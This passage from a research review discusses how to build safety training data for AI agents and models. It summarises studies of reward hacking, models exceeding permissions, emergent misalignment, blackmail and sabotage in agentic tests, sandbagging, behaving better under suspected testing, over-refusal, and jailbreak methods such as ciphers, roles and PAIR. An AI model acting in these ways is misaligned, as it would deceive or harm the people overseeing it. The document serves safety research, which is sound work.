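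(safety then helpfulness − helpfulness only) / (safety only − helpfulness only)

Each term is labeled with the training that produced the score. A value of 1 means helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means it removed all of it. The average was 0.84 at both training strengths, with individual models ranging from 0.64 to 1.05. When the order was reversed, safety training removed almost all of the helpfulness gain, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04.

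DPO discourages large departures from the starting model, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the same constraint applied during safety training, which changed the models much more. Plaut couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The experiment also covers only one benchmark and one training method, so it doesn't show that safety would survive months of reinforcement learning on code.

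The models also became less helpful roughly in proportion to how much safer they became. After safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B asked the user for the missing metformin dose, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. An agent that used its tools to find a safe course of action and then took it would typically score 3 on both. The training data contained attempts that scored well on both measures, but even training on the average of the two scores didn't teach the models to be both safe and helpful. That version had fewer training pairs, which may be part of the reason.

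Results from *Shortcuts and Boundaries* favor adding safety data early. When the penalty applied from the start, the agent violated restrictions in 4 of 48 attempts on the paid-request tasks. When researchers added the penalty after the agent had learned to exceed its permissions, the agent violated them in 34 of 48 attempts on a similar test, compared with 44 when training continued without the penalty.

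### Variety and reward-seeking

Varied training can also strengthen unwanted general habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, where the model works out what will score well and does it.

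*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward seeking from reward hacking, where a model earns reward through actions its designers didn't intend. Suppose a model considers cheating on a programming test, decides that the grader would probably notice, and writes a real solution instead. It is seeking reward without hacking. Its behavior is good, but it might have cheated if it had expected the grader not to notice.

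A simple calculation shows why variety could favor reward-seeking. Suppose training has T steps, divided equally among N environments, and each step multiplies the weight of any strategy that earns reward there by g. A skill that works in one environment gains weight in only T/N steps, while a strategy that works everywhere gains weight in all T. If r is the starting weight of the general strategy relative to the local skill, the relative weight after training is

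r · g^(T − T/N)

If r is one in a million, g is 1.02 and T is 1,000, the general strategy remains a million times weaker than the local skill when there is only one environment. Its weight relative to the local skill rises to about 0.02 with two environments, 55 with ten and 330 with 100. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that both strategies earn the same reward. But the example illustrates how a variety of environments can make up for a strategy being very unlikely at the start, which is also the conclusion of a toy model in *Physics of RL*.

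The argument depends on reward-seeking transferring between environments. If a model has to learn each grader's preferences from scratch, reward-seeking has less of an advantage. Varied environments also favor useful general skills such as arithmetic, as a reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out. They could favor respect for permissions too, if it earns reward in every environment. But reward alone can't distinguish an agent that respects permissions from one that has learned that graders check them.

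Evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Neither experiment isolates the effect of varied environments, so the prediction about variety still needs a direct test.

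For now, the prediction justifies choosing reinforcement-learning environments carefully, but not avoiding variety. It applies less directly to supervised examples, where the model copies a fixed response instead of having its own attempts graded. A new environment should not reward the agent for breaking its instructions. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, only a quarter of the tasks in one training run rewarded violations, yet the agent eventually committed profitable violations in 97.9% of restricted attempts on the paid-request tasks. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

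Builders also need tests in which the action the grader would reward differs from the intended one. Better scores on the blackmail tests can't show whether a model is seeking reward or behaving as intended, because a reward-seeking model might behave well whenever an input looks like a test.

### What the agent examples should vary

The agent portion of the fine-tuning data should vary the circumstances that determine the right action, as well as the names of the tools. Dataset builders can write several versions of one task, such as one where an assistant pays invoices and may send up to $1,000 without approval.

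| Version of the task | Right action |
|---|---|
| The invoice is for $800 | Pay it |
| The invoice is for $2,000 | Ask for approval |
| The system prompt already approves this $2,000 payment | Pay it |
| The owner withdraws approval midway | Stop before paying |
| The account number is missing but is in the records | Look it up, then pay |
| The invoice contains instructions to pay a different account | Ignore them and report the problem |
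| The user asks a harmful question unrelated to payments | Decline without using the tools |

The versions that end in payment matter as much as the others, because without them the model could learn to stop whenever money is involved. The examples should also vary the wording of the limit, its position in the system prompt, and the number of steps before the risk appears. Some should run for many turns, with the important information far from the final action.

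The easiest first step is to add unused tools and longer system prompts to existing chat examples. The builder can then write full tasks for the product's riskiest actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people. Transfer was much weaker across kinds of attack than across tools, so a builder who can add only a limited amount of data should cover more sources of risk before more tools. The builder should keep at least one tool and one source of risk out of training to measure transfer, and the score should count every forbidden call the agent attempts, including those the software blocks.

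## Personas

A model's behavior can depend on the character it presents and whom it appears to be talking to, as well as on its tools and instructions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends while keeping the same values. By that standard, a model given a new name or tone should still behave safely.

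In work on safety data, "persona" can mean the model's own character, a role someone assigns to it, or the kind of user it is serving, and each of these requires different examples.

| What varies | Example | Data it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Default character | An assistant named Claude | Good conduct by the assistant as itself, on many topics |
| Assigned character | A sarcastic tutor, a villain in a story | Harmful and harmless requests under many roles and names |
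| Apparent user | A nurse, a distressed teenager | The same request from different users, with a different response where the risk differs |

### Safety training tied to a name

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a simulated task that gave an AI a chance to sabotage cancer research. In some versions the AI was called Claude, and in others it had a randomly chosen name. The model misbehaved much more often under the other names, although its rate as Claude was still high.

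Safety training tied to the Claude character would explain the difference, but the model might also have learned to associate the name with caution during pretraining, since text on the web describes Claude as a careful assistant. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the model's safety depended partly on a name that any operator can change.

After Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's intended character, the models answered questions about values differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". The gap remained when the fine-tuning data included high-quality responses in line with that character, and Claude Opus 4.5 still had it. A model can therefore learn what Claude would say without fully adopting those views as its own. Builders can check for this by asking each question about values both ways.

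### Bad behavior that spreads

The persona selection model is one explanation of why character matters. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes it, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, examples from one narrow area can change behavior everywhere, because they are evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

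The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behavior makes a model misbehave in many other contexts. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code in response to ordinary coding requests. The model then gave violent advice in response to harmless questions and asserted that AI should enslave humans. In a plainer example from OpenAI, GPT-4o was trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

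The implied intent seems to matter. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes rival explanations based on a harmful persona, the intent behind the data and the training process. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to confine its misbehavior to the narrow area it was trained on if training adds a penalty for departing from the original model. But general misbehavior fits the training data better and is more stable.

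Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is not a wholesale switch to an evil character. They trained models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 real chatbot prompts. For each prompt, they measured how far its internal representation in the original model lay from the average for the training data. After training, the models' responses tended to be less harmful on more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated these correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Changing only the format of the training data, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, also cut misalignment by about half.

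Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship with distance in models that were only instructed to be evil, and they treat this as evidence against the persona explanation. But the correlations for those models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in Olmo the instruction produced almost the same pattern as training did. A persona could also be more active on some prompts than on others. The results fit a character that generalizes but has less influence on unfamiliar inputs, and a builder should expect the same of a good character.

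### Predicting how far a persona spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely a model's behavior on new topics follows its behavior on the training topic. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to show one of two personas, using one topic per training run. The unsafe persona gave dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, and the sycophantic persona agreed with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine. The researchers then tested the unsafe models on topics such as cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity, and the sycophantic models on topics such as finance and sports.

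For each pair of topics, they fitted the line

Φ⁻¹(p_new) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where p_trained and p_new are the shares of responses that show the persona on the training topic and the new one. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The slope β describes how strongly changes on the training topic carry over. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.6 for β, a model that gives unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions would do so on 31% of cooking questions. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the cooking rate would rise to 61%.

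Across the five models and many training settings, the line explained at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 main topic pairs. The fits were this close partly because each one included a wide range of models. Learning rates differed by a factor of up to a million, so the models ranged from having barely learned the persona to having learned it thoroughly.

Predicting a model that the researchers left out of the fit is a harder test. The median share of variation explained was 94% for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice. One exception was Olmo 3 7B, which had a slope of 0.16 when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

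Most training settings changed how strongly a model learned the persona but not the line. Weight decay, a common way to limit overfitting, changed the slope by at most 0.13 in the model examined most closely. Restricting which layers could change had a larger effect on the slope for unsafe advice. When a model was trained on medicine and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 if only the first three layers changed and 0.37 if only the last three did. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers changed.

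Someone building safety data wants the trained behavior to spread broadly, so these results are a reason to avoid fine-tuning only the last layers. That advice is tentative because both personas were bad. For good behavior, a builder could still fit the line on several small training runs and use it to estimate performance on untested topics.

### Whether good behavior spreads as readily

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tried the reverse of emergent misalignment. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had learned to be helpful but gave unsafe answers to over 90% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered either a broad range of harms, only harassment, or only illegal acts. A larger model wrote the safe responses according to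 one of four sets of ethical principles.

Every narrow dataset made the model safer on other harms, including categories the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Even the least effective one cut harmful answers by about 56 percentage points, and broad data worked better still. The safety tests came from HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, so a general habit of refusing could explain much of the improvement. But that habit can't explain why models trained on consequentialist responses became more likely to endorse utilitarian statements, while models trained on duty-based responses became less likely to do so. The models had learned some of the ethical outlook behind the narrow examples.

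The broadest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with difficult conversations and rewarded 15 traits in them, such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. The model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations than one trained with the same amount of computation on ordinary data alone, and its scores averaged 9.1 points higher across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

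In another run, the 5% came entirely from health conversations. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. A run that kept the multi-topic conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations. The rewarded behavior therefore mattered more than the topic of the conversations.

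The model also became more cautious, with refusals rising from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. Refusal doesn't explain all of the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only prompts that neither model refused.

Good behavior clearly can spread, but these studies don't show that it spreads as readily as bad behavior. Experiments on emergent misalignment usually start from a well-behaved model, which can get much worse but only slightly better. A fair comparison would use equal amounts of good and bad data on one topic and start from a model that behaves well about half the time.

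Both bad and good personas can be fragile under further training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI were as vulnerable to emergent misalignment as models pretrained without it.

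### Characters that users and operators assign

A strong default character can carry over into assigned roles. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by prompting models to play a harmful medical adviser. Across five health and mental-health evaluations, the ordinary model's average score fell by 0.251, from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's score fell by 0.119, from 0.455 to 0.336, so it was still noticeably less safe in the harmful role. Both models improved by about the same amount when told to play a careful adviser, so the training had not made the model ignore assigned roles in general.

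In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) describe a way to strengthen a model's default character. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. A larger model answered prompts in character, and they used DPO to train three small models to prefer those answers to their own. Each small model then generated 12,000 reflections on its character and conversations with itself as further training data.

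When the researchers told the models to stop role-playing and respond naturally, models trained to have a character stayed in it more reliably than models given one in a system prompt. In another test, the untrained model wrote the first reply and the trained model continued the conversation. A classifier recognized the intended character in Llama 3.1 8B's replies with a score of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.79 when the training data left out text the model had written itself.

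These tests measured tone and traits, not refusal of harmful requests. In one example, the loving, nonchalant and humanity-focused versions of Llama all declined to say where to buy steroids, each in its own manner. Builders want this behavior, but the method also made the malicious character more durable, so it does not by itself make a character safe.

Default training also leaves gaps when an attacker uses a role to disguise a harmful request. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on wording, training on past-tense requests gave no protection against persona-based attacks, so the data must include harmful requests made through a role. It must also include harmless requests made through the same roles, to avoid the over-refusal seen in Claude v1.3.

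### Different kinds of user

Safe behavior should mostly stay the same when a model is assigned a role, but the right response can change with the user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports automatic safety ratings of health and financial advice, with and without information about the user. Health advice that was rated 5 out of 7 without this information was rated only 4 with it for users of medium vulnerability, and the gap was larger for more vulnerable users. A safety judge given only the request and response would miss this problem, so builders should also give it the user's circumstances.

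The risks that safety data must cover depend partly on the user's age. *GrandGuard* (2026) divides the risks that chatbots pose to older adults into 50 types, and it cites separate benchmarks for children and teenagers. Such lists help developers find kinds of input missing from their training data, but they don't show how much data each kind needs.

Training a model to have generally good character seems to help it respond to users in distress. In one of Jagadeesh and colleagues' examples, a user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, asks only for calming films. The ordinary model recommends films, while the trait-trained model first warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urges the user to get medical advice. After trait training, scores on two tests of mental-health support rose from 0.385 to 0.479 and from 0.463 to 0.519. A version trained without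 any health or science conversations showed similar gains.

The model's score on a test of unhealthy emotional reliance rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1.000, but refusals on such tests rose by 33 points. Refusing a distressed person can itself be harmful, so this part of the data needs examples of supporting the person as well as setting limits.

Expertise is harder to cover because a model usually can't verify it. Suppose a user asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. A nurse may need the figure and the exceptions, a parent may need the dose for a child, and someone who has just described suicidal thoughts needs a different response. The training set should include all three. It should also include harmful requests with false claims of expertise, so that the model learns not to answer because of the claim alone, and ordinary questions from older or distressed users that deserve ordinary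 answers.

### When personas need their own data

It makes sense to train the default character first, because this can improve the model's behavior on many topics and give some protection when the model is assigned a role. This training may be enough for a product with one named assistant, a fixed system prompt and no role-play. The builder can check by running the same harmful requests and their benign counterparts under the default name, several other names and a few roles. If the failure rates are similar, separate persona data can wait.

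If the model fails more often under other names, the easiest remedy to try is replacing the assistant's name in part of the existing safety data. For products that let operators design characters, and for companion or storytelling products, the safety data should include assigned roles from the start, and testing should use roles left out of training.

The data should include examples for different kinds of users wherever the right answer depends on the user. General good character may help a model detect that a user is at risk, but it can't give the model facts such as the correct dose for a child or the warning signs of a scam aimed at older people. The builder can start with the product's most likely users and the topics where a wrong answer would harm them most.

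## Examples that explain their reasons

Besides varying the names, tools, languages and wordings in the inputs, the builder of a safety dataset can write responses that show why an action is right as well as which action to take. A model that learns the reason might apply it to inputs that the data leaves out, and the builder would then need to cover fewer kinds of input.

### Training on the test itself

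Kutasov and colleagues first tried to stop Claude's blackmail by adding the kind of input its safety training data lacked. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios modeled on the agentic misalignment tests, such as one in which an assistant could advance its goal by sabotaging a competing AI's work. They averaged misalignment rates over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average was 22% before this training.

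The researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant handling these scenarios, after a language-model judge removed those in which the assistant took the unethical option. The rate fell only to 15%. Filtering with the preference model that scores responses in Anthropic's reinforcement learning worked even less well. The researchers think this model, like Claude, was poor at recognizing good conduct in such situations.

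The gain was probably small because the responses contained little that was new. Sonnet 4 already declined the unethical option most of the time, and the filter kept examples of it doing so.

The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction in the system prompt, which they deleted before training so that the model would learn to respond that way without being told. The best instruction was to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception, and be willing to argue against an unjust rule while leaving the final decision to humans. The new responses discussed ethics more, whereas the earlier ones had often just ignored the unethical option.

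| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Both 30-million-token datasets covered the right kind of input, and in both the assistant always declined the unethical option. Coverage therefore can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. Size can't explain it either, since some comparisons gave similar results when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

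This complicates the hold-out test, because its transfer formula assumes that the added examples are good. If a builder had used the filtered transcripts for the "included" run and the advice data for the "left out" run, the share of the benefit that transfers would be (22 − 1) / (22 − 15), or 3. A value that far above 1 is a sign that the included examples need better responses.

Training on a test also makes the test unreliable as a measure of how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. Yet in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one jailbreak. But they see blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem, and training away the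 blackmail made the rest of that problem harder to detect.

### Advice to a user with a dilemma

In the advice data, the user is the one who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant helps them think it through. The assistant has no goal of its own at stake, and the conversations don't require it to use tools.

In one conversation, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid complains that attacks move faster than the staff who must approve any defense affecting over 10% of the network. The rule exists because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The architect asks how far to raise the threshold. Claude declines to pick a number because that decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It suggests finding out why the earlier response failed, automating only small and reversible defenses, and speeding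 up the approval process.

Training on three million tokens of this advice data worked as well on the tests as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, with about 28 times less data. The post's introduction gives the misalignment rate as zero, but the later comparisons imply about 1%. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more situations.

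The model's reasoning on the blackmail test changed too. Models that blackmail often call it an ethical gray area and then decide that their assigned goal outweighs the concern. After the advice training, the model listed five options, including blackmail, gossip and compliance. It rejected blackmail as coercion to preserve itself and accepted the company's decision to replace it as legitimate.

### Six steps and two ablations

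Kutasov and colleagues made the advice data in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how the model should behave, into sections that separate prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the system prompt and the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and rewrite them.
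5. Generate a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

Step 4 mostly makes the prompts more realistic. Claude's invented users tended to introduce themselves by name, explain too much background and write in neat paragraphs. Skipping step 4 raised the misalignment rate to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Skipping step 6 raised it to 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training.

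The topic of the conversations had little effect by itself. The responses from step 5 already gave advice about ethical dilemmas, and the model wrote them with part of the constitution in context, but almost all the benefit depended on a second pass over the text.

### Principles or better responses

Kutasov and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that reasons matter more than actions. The ablation is consistent with this, because step 6 brings the principles in the response closer to the constitution. But rewriting could also remove careless advice, make the responses more consistent, or improve them in other ways that have little to do with stated reasons. They didn't test rewriting the responses for general quality without showing Claude the constitution, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better reasons from the effect of generally better responses.

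The comparison on test-like scenarios comes closer to isolating the effect of the reasons, since the assistant declined the unethical option in both datasets, but its conduct still differed. In a sample response written with the added instruction, the assistant finds that an unfair performance measure threatens its position. It completes its assigned work, documents the problem and objects through proper channels. In a sample written without the instruction, the assistant rejects sabotage but mostly weighs how the situation affects its goals. The responses written with the instruction may therefore have taught the model a better alternative to sabotage as well as a reason to avoid it.

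The researchers also found that the input still matters. Misalignment fell further when they trained the model on well-behaved responses preceded by a system prompt telling the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. The model had to behave well despite instructions that encouraged the opposite, much as harmless examples in a jailbreak's style teach a model to ignore the style.

A builder could settle this by comparing three versions of the same advice data. The first would keep each recommendation but remove the explanation. The second would rewrite the full responses for clarity and accuracy without the specification, and the third would rewrite them with it. If the second and third worked equally well, general quality would be the cause, and the builder could edit the responses without first writing detailed principles. Until someone runs this comparison, it is safest to copy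 the whole procedure, including the rewrite.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI had published a related method over a year earlier in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how it trained its o-series reasoning models to consult safety rules before answering. Deliberative alignment puts the text of the rules into the training data. Previous methods used written rules only to label or score responses, so the model had to infer the rules from many examples.

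1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives this model a safety-related request, with the relevant part of its specification in the system prompt. The model reasons about the rules and answers.
3. A reward model that has the specification scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and the answer together, so the model learns to recall the rules from memory.
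5. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same reward model providing the reward.

Context distillation adds guidance to the prompt and deletes it before training, as Anthropic does with its added instructions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods differ in where the reasons appear. OpenAI trains the hidden reasoning before an answer, whereas Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking and trained the explanation the user reads.

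OpenAI illustrates the result with a request in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code. The user asks for an untraceable payment method so the police can't find him, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The o1 model decodes the request in its reasoning, recognizes the trick, checks the request against the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. Encoded requests had been the clearest case of mismatched generalization, but a model that first puts the request into plain words can apply its safety training to it.

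On public tests, o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google while refusing fewer harmless requests. OpenAI also reports strong generalization to safety scenarios outside the training data, but its announcement gives no figures for this. The comparison with other companies' models can't substitute for those figures, because o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety data. According to the paper's introduction, reproduced in *LLMs之o3*, supervised fine-tuning established the habit of reasoning about safety and reinforcement learning refined it.

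The method also works with principles broader than a content policy. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how the company and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a general specification against scheming. They measured scheming as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. On one test, the trained o4-mini deliberately underperformed in none of 600 samples. After further training for capabilities, it did so in 14 of 600, according to a draft passage quoted in *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming*. None of the 14 cited the specification. The researchers left the passage out of their final paper because they hadn't had time to validate it fully, but it fits the idea that the protection depends on the model recalling its rules.

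### Safety knowledge that refusals leave unused

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts fixed while changing plain refusals into reasoned ones, which neither company's headline comparison does. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, they tested this method, which they call Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, on public data and base versions of Llama 3.1.

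The researchers first asked whether a model trained on refusals lacks the knowledge to recognize an unfamiliar attack or just fails to use it. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 harmful requests with short refusals and 30,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. It answered only 3.5% of plain harmful requests, but 45.5% to 92.0% of requests disguised by four kinds of attack absent from training. When the researchers sampled up to 64 responses to each attack and counted only the safest, average attack success fell from 61.4% to 18.4%.

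Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had enough safety knowledge and used it unreliably. The measurement is generous, though. If a model refuses with probability q, the chance of at least one refusal in N attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^N

A model that refuses 5% of the time, for any reason, has a 96% chance of refusing at least once in 64 samples, so it would usually appear to recognize that it should refuse. The sampling shows that the model can produce safe responses, but not that it understood the requests.

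Training on reasons is a better test of the same idea. The researchers gave GPT-4o the harmful requests with guidelines to reason in steps, consider several approaches, reflect on its progress, and score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1. Before answering, it had to check the lowest score and refuse if that score warranted it. One model then checked that the reasoning followed the guidelines, and another checked that the answer was a refusal. The researchers deleted the guidelines before training. The table compares attack success for the 8-billion-parameter model on the four unseen attacks.

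| Attack | 800 refusals | 5,000 refusals | 800 reasoned refusals | 5,000 reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak templates from the web | 31.5% | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Conversation in a supposed cipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Request in the past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |
| Average | 57.9% | 61.4% | 24.0% | 16.3% |

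Training on six times as many plain refusals made the model no safer against these attacks on average. Changing the responses to the first 800 requests improved safety far more. The larger datasets also contained 12 times as many helpful examples, which may have made the model more compliant and hidden some benefit from the extra refusals. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that better responses can protect against wordings that were not in the training data.

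The researchers explain the result with a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models that train on one kind of data and face another:

ε_test ≤ ε_train + d + λ

Here ε_train and ε_test are the error rates on the training inputs and the unseen attacks, d is the distance between the two kinds of input in the model's internal representation, and λ is an error that no model of this type can avoid. The model already refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so more refusals could lower only ε_train, which was already close to zero. Reasoning is supposed to reduce d by making the model represent disguised requests more like plain ones. In plots of the models' activations, unseen attacks overlapped with harmless requests after refusal training and mostly separated from them after reasoning training. But the plots don't measure d, and a large d allows failures without guaranteeing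 them, so the bound is more useful for describing the result than for predicting it.

In an attack called PAIR, another model keeps revising its prompt until it works. PAIR succeeded 68% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, usually by inventing a role or a story. When the researchers added a guideline about such roles to the prompt at the time of use, success fell to 14%. The same guideline did not help the model trained on plain refusals, where the attack's success rate stayed at 96%. A model that has learned to reason from guidelines can apparently use a new one immediately, so a builder could cover a newly discovered kind of attack by adding a sentence or two to the prompt while preparing training data.

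The method did less well on an already safety-trained Llama model, where persuasion attacks still succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 2% and 4% for two methods that directly train the model's internal representations. Reasoned responses may therefore be better than plain ones but still not be the best available defense against a given attack. Wang and colleagues also tested usefulness only on code, mathematics and tool use, where the reasoning model did slightly better on average. Those tasks rarely resemble harmful requests, and every harmful training example ended in refusal, so a builder who copies the method should add benign requests paired with reasoning that ends in a helpful answer.

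### Few scenarios, tested by the developer

Anthropic's figures come from three scenarios, and Anthropic wrote the scenarios, the training data and the wider assessment. A set of responses that happens to suit those tests could look more general than it is. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling data and coaching whistleblowers. Good behavior in the older scenarios doesn't show that a model will behave well in new ones.

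The model might also recognize the tests. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the study that introduced the scenarios, found that Claude misbehaved less when it stated it was in a test than when it stated the situation was real. Training on advice about openly described dilemmas could teach a model to give careful ethical answers when a dilemma is obvious, without making it better at noticing one buried in routine work. Apollo Research says training against scheming should generalize far beyond its data, hold up when a model suspects a test, and work on models that already have bad goals. There is good evidence that training on the advice data meets the first requirement, but not that it meets the other two.

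Evidence from outside Anthropic helps with part of this objection. It includes the academic experiments on Llama and OpenAI's training on 15 beneficial traits, which Jagadeesh and colleagues tested on many public evaluations built by other researchers. Each training conversation had its own criteria for a good response, and the situations were hard enough that neither blanket refusal nor generic helpfulness would work. The trained model became less deceptive when using tools, although the training did not target tool use. This is close to what Anthropic found with its advice data, but it comes from another company's models and from reinforcement learning. A lucky match between one dataset and three tests is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the problem of test recognition remains open.

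### Where the reasons come from

In the Llama experiments, GPT-4o, a much more capable model, wrote the explanations. Training on a stronger model's outputs has had mixed results. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, which made the models less safe (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*). *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) paired seven teachers with six students and found that a safety gap remained however capable the teacher was. It traced some of the unsafe behavior to the student's base model.

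Anthropic's experiment shows that a stronger teacher isn't necessary. Claude Sonnet 4 improved after training on advice data it had written itself. The researchers chose it to write the data over the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus was more prone to agentic misalignment. The add-on for agents in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* also worked better with a model's own safe responses than with those from another developer's model. The method requires a model that behaves well when given the specification and time to revise, so that training can make this its normal behavior. A small model that can't apply the specification even under these conditions will still need a teacher.

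Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *On Deliberative Alignment* that a model judging its own training outputs can entrench its initial mistakes. An earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, gives a reason for less concern. It argues that a model can understand a rule it doesn't yet follow, as a person trying to break a verbal habit can hear each lapse, so it is qualified to correct itself. This holds for clear rules but is doubtful for unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's own preference model is a counterexample, since filtering with it gave worse results than filtering with a judge that had a narrow question to answer. Builders should therefore have people read a sample of the explanations for each new kind of situation before training on them.

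Mowshowitz also objects that following written rules is a small part of being aligned. Explanations teach whatever the specification contains, so a builder can't expect them to supply a principle it omits.

### Reasons that justify harm

A model that can argue for the right action can use the same ability to justify a wrong one. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that models trained to reason about mathematics or code began to talk themselves into complying with harmful requests, for example by assuming that the user had an innocent purpose. Claude's description of blackmail as a gray area was a similar rationalization.

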